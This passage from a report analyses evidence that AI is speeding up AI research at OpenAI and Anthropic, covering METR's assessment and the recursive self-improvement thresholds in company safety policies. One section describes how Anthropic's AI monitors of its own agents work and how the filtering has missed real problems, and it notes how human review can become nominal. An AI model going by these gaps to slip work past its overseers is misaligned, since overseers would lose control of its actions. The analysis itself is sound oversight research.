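The last part of the left-hand side reflects that the second process matters less as it becomes more efficient. With a share of 90 percent, the left-hand side is 2.1, well above the threshold. It falls to 1 when the share reaches about 53 percent. By then the laboratory is 4.7 times as efficient as it was at the start, and even perfecting the second process would only slightly more than double the laboratory's efficiency again. An outside observer could mistake the early part of such a spurt for the start of a lasting acceleration.

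A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving reaches a natural ceiling. If a kernel already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. Benchmarks have ceilings too. When Tan and colleagues ran three rounds of harness improvement on six leading models, the average gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2. But four of the models were by then solving about 94 percent of the tasks, so their gains shrank partly because the benchmark left them little room to improve.

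Benchmark ceilings are a weaker explanation for the Qwen model, whose average score was still only about 66 percent after five rounds. Tan and colleagues think the loop was running out of existing abilities to build on. MetaRSI-v1 can organise and strengthen abilities that a model already shows occasionally, but without information from outside the loop, it can't write good training data about something the model has never been able to do.

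Improvement also depends on how a system searches. A search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent can get stuck, because a rewrite that scores slightly worse may make a much better one possible later. *Beneath the Surface* found that the strongest agent at any moment need not be the one with the most room for improvement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier versions, so that each hyperagent replaced the last, the typical score on paper reviews fell from 71 percent to zero.

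None of these limits has to be permanent. If AI also learns to improve the first process, that process's share of the cost falls and progress can speed up again. A laboratory with many parts to improve might therefore go through several spurts of progress, each ending when something that AI can't yet improve becomes the main cost.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. A model could get better at designing training methods without getting better at running a business or treating patients.

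For broad capabilities to accelerate too, it isn't enough that algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. One also has to consider how strongly efficiency affects broad capabilities, and whether that effect is weakening:

total feedback through narrow capabilities + change in the effect on broad capabilities > 1

Suppose the total feedback is 1.3, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If every 1 percent gain in efficiency makes its effect on broad capabilities 0.5 percent weaker, the feedback for broad capabilities is only 0.8. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while growth in broad capabilities slowed. This could happen if practical work depended on data that better algorithms couldn't supply.

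There is some reason to expect such a split. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields. Of these loops, 53 were in fields where researchers could check practical work by running tests or a simulation, or by reproducing a published result. Judging by exam-style questions, models knew about as much about economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decision-making as about the other fields, but these five had almost no improvement loops.

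Exam scores probably also overstate how broad a model's abilities are. Across six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on questions about the same field. This comparison is rough because the two scores came from different systems in five of the six pairs.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, which would have real economic effects. They expect progress in messier fields to lag, at least at first.

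But narrow progress could also improve broader capabilities. An agent optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning after its release. Either would help with work where data are scarce, and a model that could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience might not need a large custom dataset for every profession. Broad capabilities could then catch up quickly, even though they were never the loop's target.

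The disagreement is about whether an agent with narrow skills could make such a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues think agents may be good at measurable gains but much less good at major breakthroughs, which could require research taste that is hard to score. An agent might also discard a breakthrough that looks unimpressive on the benchmark guiding its search. But an agent that can test thousands of ideas might find a breakthrough without good taste, as long as the benefit shows up in a small experiment.

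The existing experiments offer limited support for spillover. AIDE² did well on a weather model it had never seen, and hyperagents applied useful habits from reviewing papers to grading mathematics. Both results show that gains can extend well beyond the original tasks. In each case, though, the new task also had a clear score to raise, as did paper reviewing, where the score came from human decisions. An agent may get better at raising scores of any kind without getting better at deciding what is worth measuring.

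## Is AI speeding up AI research now?

Experiments on small systems can isolate what is causing an improvement, but they can't show whether a whole company is doing research faster. The best evidence for that comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have published figures on how much their staff use agents and how much work results, and Anthropic let METR spend eleven weeks examining how fast its models are improving. Agent use is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence of progress, because a laboratory can run more agents without writing more useful code. It can also write more code without testing more ideas, and test more ideas without finding better ones.

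### Agents at work

In its November report, OpenAI put the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Both figures are based on the list prices an outside customer would pay. They measure cost rather than benefit, so an overnight run that finds nothing counts as much as an equally expensive one that finds a serious bug.

In September OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. It is the total hours run by all agents, including those launched by other agents, divided by eight. If a researcher runs six agents for four hours, that counts as three agent-workdays,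 even if five of the six repeat the same failed search. The figure could also understate output, because an agent can sometimes do in an hour what takes a person a day.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring technical problems. Kahn reports that they stopped because agents now handle much of that work. This observation is less precise, but it may be better evidence that the agents are useful, because the researchers could have kept asking their colleagues and evidently preferred not to.

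### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same amount of code per person per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It was about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

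With some assumptions, the figure can still be turned into an estimate of how much more research each person gets done. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as planning, reading and interpreting results. Suppose also that AI helps only with the code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most done. The formula that combined labour and compute earlier can then combine code with other work, and σ again measures how well one replaces the other:

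| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The result hardly depends on σ, because people move their time to where it is most useful. If code and other work are complements, faster coding makes the other work the bottleneck, and researchers shift towards it. They would then write eight times as much code in a sixth of their time only if coding had become enormously faster. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so part of the eightfold increase in code comes from spending more time on it. The two can't be perfect complements, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work and would have no use for more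 than twice as much code.

All three rows are calculated as if a line of code were still worth what it used to be. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same function, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold, and with σ at 1 each person gets 2.1 times as much research done. If half of the remaining code is for things that were barely worth building, each person gets only 1.5 times as much done. Anthropic's codebase also includes code for products the company sells, and improving that code doesn't directly improve the next model.

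However, the calculation counts only AI's help with code, and by now AI clearly helps with other work too. A gain of 1.5 to 3 times per person seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure, as long as researchers aren't writing code mainly because it has become easy or fun.

### More experiments and better choices

In mid-August 2026, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of progress than lines of code, because researchers learn from experiments. But it doesn't show how large the experiments were or what anyone learned from them. If AI agents let a researcher run thirty experiments a month instead of ten, and she learns something from three instead of two, her experiments have tripled but her findings have risen by half. OpenAI warns that research has many potential bottlenecks and that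 the overall pace of research probably won't grow as much as these measures.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether the work is improving in quality as well as quantity. One measure is the share of coding sessions in which Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, this share reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other help. Claude tested one setting after another and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days.

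Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, and it may miss subtle errors that the first copy also missed. Anthropic adds that the success rate can change in the short term when staff ask for different things.

Anthropic also measured research judgement. In sessions from early 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

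Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so 64 percent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that models are improving at a part of research where agents have done badly, though the test covers only the next step in an investigation and not the choice of what to investigate.

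### How much faster researchers think they are

In a March 2026 poll, 130 research employees at Anthropic compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. Their median answer was a fourfold uplift, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold gain from internal models, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

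There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers worked on real tasks from open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and not on others. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

That trial used models of about the same generation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found is almost no evidence about today's tools. METR has since found it difficult to run the same kind of trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that 30 to 50 percent of the programmers in its study were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If programmers hold back every task where AI helps, the trial will find no benefit, although AI would have cut the total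 time by a quarter. METR therefore thinks its later estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low.

The finding that people are poor judges of their own speed has held up. METR (2026) cited it in May when reviewing a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

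Even employees who accurately estimate their own productivity gains may not be measuring how useful AI is to the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed this definition, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved such a gain.

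Estimates of the time AI saves can overstate the value of its work when people would otherwise have left that work undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put the job off for a long time, presumably because it was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

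### METR inside Anthropic

Faster coding and more experiments matter to the loop only if they make models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first attempt by an outside group with extensive access to a leading laboratory's data to measure this effect directly.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict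 reviewed this person's work.

METR could see scores for unreleased models, but it did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

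The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

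Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

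The hidden evidence was also inconclusive. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were quite unsure how to put it together. The 80 percent figure is therefore best treated as an informed judgement by people who have seen more than anyone else outside the company. It is somewhat reassuring that, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

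### How firm is the doubling?

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean that almost nothing has changed. The result depends heavily on which models are included. With only public models, a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the data, with progress at the usual rate before and after it. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and, according to Mowshowitz, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

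When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to what their models can do.

The choice of starting date can also make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress ran at 6 points a year until September 2024 and at 14 afterward, the baseline would average about 11.5 points a year. Progress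 after October 2025 would then look 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, even though the rate had not changed since September 2024.

That can't account for a 1.9-fold increase, and Anthropic's models may not have followed the general trend. But METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

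Combining companies' revenue can exaggerate an acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. An index that tracks the best model from any developer could accelerate for a similar reason when a faster-improving laboratory takes the lead.

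Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same period. In April 2026 it said AI was well short of doubling its overall progress. In its public risk report in August, it estimated that AI had made research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These estimates agree fairly well with METR's later one, but they are not independent of it because both rest on Anthropic's data.

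The combined evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. It is much weaker for a full doubling, and weaker still for the industry as a whole.

### AI, or more chips for research?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. To combine labour with the compute that runs experiments, Tadepalli uses a model that Greenblatt had proposed:

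software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If both double, progress becomes twice as fast.

Suppose first that AI-assisted labour did everything. To make progress 1.9 times as fast with no extra compute, labour would have to become 1.9^(1/0.55) times as productive, which is about 3.2. This is less than staff report, but a little more than the growth in code suggests:

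| Gain in labour | Basis | Speed-up with no extra research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Code, after generous discounts | 1.2 times |
| 2.8 times | Code, taken at face value | 1.8 times |
| 3.2 times | What a 1.9-fold speed-up requires | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | Staff poll, March 2026 | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 3.9 times |

Tadepalli objects that a sensible company would also increase its research compute. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, each chip used to test them becomes more valuable. If the price of chips stays constant, the company should keep adding them until research compute has also doubled. Progress then doubles too, so a 1.9-fold speed-up needs only a 1.9-fold gain in labour, along with 1.9 times the research compute the company would otherwise have used.

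In this case, labour supplies 55 percent of the speed-up and compute 45 percent. Dividing the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives AI 44 percent of the total and research compute 36 percent, with the remaining 20 percent coming from other causes. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without its final training runs growing any faster.

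The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy extra research compute in a tight market or take it from training and customers, and both get more expensive as it needs more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his reply that AI's part of the joint contribution would rise from 55 to 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. In the model, a company facing that increase would expand its research compute by only about 23 percent if its labour became twice as productive.

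A company might also have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a laboratory that thinks constantly about how to use its compute. One researcher interviewed for METR's assessment described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which gives his view some support. A company would have reason to give more chips to researchers who want them and have run out of things to code.

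None of this shows that Anthropic expanded its research compute faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth at that rate would have supported the old pace of progress as well as the new one. To explain an acceleration, research compute would have to have grown faster after October 2025. Total spending doesn't show whether it did, because it also includes training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. A few years of such figures, with experiments listed separately, would do much to settle the argument.

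METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". Suppose AI makes labour 1.9 times as productive and the company responds with 1.9 times the research compute. Without the AI, the company would have no reason to buy the extra chips, so the whole speed-up could be attributed to AI. But if the company had the AI and not the extra chips, progress would still be 1.4 times as fast as before, and by that measure AI is responsible for about half of the speed-up. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the compute that it made worth buying.

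If METR did count this way, its method makes sense for measuring what AI has changed at Anthropic. Tadepalli's method is the right one for measuring self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition happens with fixed inputs. If AI's share is 44 percent, it accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.9 increase in pace (from 1 to 1.9), and Anthropic's pace without the extra chips would have been about 1.4 times the old one.

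### Why the gain in labour could be much larger

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than threefold, and she takes into account two things that the 3.2 figure leaves out.

Growth in training compute didn't speed up, according to METR. If training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute still contributes the same as before, algorithms have to improve 2.8 times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, since the average of 2.8 and 1 is 1.9. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra research compute, that speedup in algorithms takes a 6.5-fold gain in labour.

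Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, laboratories kept up their pace by hiring people and adding chips at a fairly constant rate. Sustaining a faster pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing. Cotra therefore puts the gain in labour at perhaps tenfold by now, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report.

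The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's estimates ranged from fourfold to ninefold even before she allowed for discoveries getting harder, and the staff reports are informal estimates of a kind that has been badly wrong before. She also assumed that research compute grew no faster than before. If Anthropic increased it in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli expects, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would have been enough to make algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast.

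So the same measured speed-up could reflect a gain in labour of around twofold or around tenfold. Nobody outside Anthropic can narrow this range much without knowing how fast its research compute grew and how much of its progress came from algorithms. The redactions cover the estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR published no breakdown of AI's contribution by stage of training.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

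Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19 because of AI. If AI's help stayed at its current level, the rate would gradually fall back towards 10 points a year as discoveries got harder. The same would happen if a laboratory doubled its staff once and then returned to its normal rate of hiring. Progress can keep speeding up only if each new model adds enough help to more than offset the growing difficulty.

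Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a threshold of 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point, which gives a rough idea of how close Anthropic might be to a self-sustaining loop. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour is near the top of the plausible range. With research compute fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that this gain would yield about 3.5 times as much research effort. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 8 percent a point, roughly half the threshold. The figure is lower if the further points gained by the latest internal models are included.

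Most of the growth in Anthropic's code came after the end of 2025, so the latest models may be adding considerably more per point than this average. Even the average would be enough if the threshold is 7 percent, which it would be if algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. But if the gain in labour is only twofold, research effort on fixed compute rises about 1.5-fold, or less than 3 percent per point, which is well below either threshold. METR's result makes it more likely that Anthropic is near the threshold, but it doesn't establish whether the company is above or below it.

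A speedup is even weaker evidence that AI can do research autonomously, because a laboratory could double its pace with agents that are useless without human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

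## Can a threshold be identified?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. That threshold mainly concerns how fast models improve. A laboratory can meet it without agents that could work unsupervised, and without feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating on fixed inputs. Thresholds for AI research come in four kinds:

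| Threshold | What someone has to measure | How early it warns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI could build its successor | Performance on research tasks, compared with that of staff | Before the company relies on the ability, if the tests are hard enough | Models outgrow the tests, and the tests leave out choosing what to work on |
| Autonomy: people do little of the work | Who starts, checks and approves each step | When the company grants the permissions | People may approve work that they haven't understood |
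| Speed: progress is, say, twice as fast as before | Models' scores over time | After the research has already sped up | Extra chips or one unusually good model can look like a faster trend |
| Feedback: the total is above 1 | How much each better model adds to research | Before a large speed-up, in principle | The uncertainty is larger than the distance to the threshold |

A laboratory could cross these in almost any order.

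### What a model can do

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of that, OpenAI would accept either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress at a rate where a model generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

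OpenAI calls an agent that outperforms its scientists a leading indicator and a fivefold pace of progress a lagging one, but one might occur without the other. A shortage of experiments could limit how much such agents speed up progress, and a fivefold pace might still depend on people choosing the projects.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a two-part test, and meeting either part is enough. The capability part is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 million a day, agents that did the same work for $4 million a day would count. They would not meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition of automatability, which requires equal cost, and a laboratory on a fixed budget would slow down if it switched to them.

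Anthropic tracks this ability with CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that came up inside the company and have since been solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

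The newer Mythos model did worse than the older one, even though Anthropic had left out problems that the older one solves reliably, so a difference of a few points means little. The size of the latest advance also depends on the test. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench, but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which is about a month of progress. Staff had already noticed every CoBench problem and thought it worth solving, so the test can't measure whether a model would have noticed these problems or chosen to work on them.

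Capability tests give early warning only while models still fail them. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. METR pointed out that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no, and in a group of 16 each answer is worth about six percentage points. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish it. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

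### How much people are involved

A company can tell when it is about to cross an autonomy threshold without waiting for test results, because it grants the permissions itself. It could use the three levels in Chen and colleagues' survey (human review of every change, automatic selection with human audits, and no human review) and commit to having certain safeguards in place before moving from one level to the next.

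The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on guidance of this sort. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations makes sense, because the same model can be a coding assistant if a person merges its changes and part of an autonomous loop if it can start training runs. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

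Levels of autonomy can also hide how little the people in the process do. If a reviewer has eight hours to approve 2,000 changes, she has about 14 seconds for each. A person formally reviews everything, but the agents' work goes through unless something looks obviously wrong.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is a real example of the middle level. AI monitors read records of the agents' work, and a second automated stage filters out common false alarms. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. The filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems, according to Mowshowitz. People audit this system, but the problems they can catch depend mostly on which records the filters leave in.

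### How fast progress runs

The other part of Anthropic's test concerns speed, and has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff or compute.
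- It must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, so effective compute, which combines them, grew ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year, since two years at the old pace multiply effective compute by nine twice. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the old pace. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach the 81-fold gain, which is three times their old rate of progress.

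An earlier version of the policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's model, that alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast. The company clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the pace of progress.

The pace is hard to measure even with a clear definition. Suppose two laboratories have each been gaining 10 points a year on an index. The first releases a model that adds five points at once, then continues at the old pace. The second doubles its pace. After six months both have gained 10 points, and after a year the first has gained 15 and the second 20. If each score could be off by two points, it might take most of a year to tell a single jump from a faster trend.

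In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits Anthropic's own scores quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has accelerated, but its underlying pace has not doubled.

### How strong the feedback is

Feedback above 1 is the only one of the four thresholds that directly defines self-sustaining acceleration. In principle it could also give plenty of warning, because feedback slightly above 1 changes the pace very little at first.

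Nobody can measure feedback well enough to use it as a trigger. If a laboratory's best estimate is 0.8 and it could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true value is between 0.53 and 1.2, a range that includes the threshold of 1. Feedback can also fall back below 1 after rising above it.

The third condition in Anthropic's speed test is close to a feedback threshold, because it requires that the present trend would lead to greater acceleration. But the test doesn't require inputs to stay fixed, so a laboratory could meet all three conditions with feedback below 1 if its progress was accelerating partly because it kept buying more chips.

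### Anthropic's test from August to November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covered its models up to July 15. The company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, so it did not consider the threshold met. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the original speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been key to sustaining the faster pace. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data.

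Anthropic described a doubling of the pace of progress as a potential early warning of a loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion in a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 3.1 to 10.5 times the pace of the ninefold annual growth in the policy's example. The warning threshold of 2 is therefore not far below the dangerous range. If the pace doubled every year, a laboratory would go from 2 to 3.1 times the old pace in about eight months.

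METR had read the private version of the August report, and on November 5 it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning line. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had calculated a value of 1.97 from the private report, and the gap between that and the threshold of 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates.

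By then Anthropic had begun the process of selling shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
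- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

One day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain, and it did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. The assessment is compatible with the filing, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

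The measured speed-up seems to have changed little between July and October, since METR's later estimate from the index was 1.9. Anthropic's expectations did change, but outsiders can't examine them. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's assessment, and it doesn't specify in the filing which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

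Including expectations in the test was still sensible. Benchmark scores measure models that a laboratory has already built, so by the time they show a doubling, the faster research is already months old. But expectations also give the company more discretion. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could make its forecasts slightly more cautious, and nobody outside could tell.

### What a trigger is for

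A company's promise to take precautions when AI research becomes dangerous means little unless the company defines "dangerous". Early safety policies were meant to solve this with if-then commitments, in which a company agrees beforehand to take a specified action if a model reaches a specified capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

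A threshold set in advance is most useful when a company would rather ignore it. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading laboratory crosses one of its own thresholds in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find a reason to disregard it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find a reason to make an exception. He accepts that a company may sometimes relax a threshold on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to set a strict one, but he thinks companies now do so too easily.

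Anthropic's threshold now triggers much less than a pause. The company plans to:

- finish ambitious security projects
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats
- test its models' behaviour systematically
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its reward programme for outside testers
- publish reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

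The policy also contains stronger recommendations for the whole industry, such as protecting models against theft by the best-resourced states. Anthropic won't commit to following these alone, because it thinks if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

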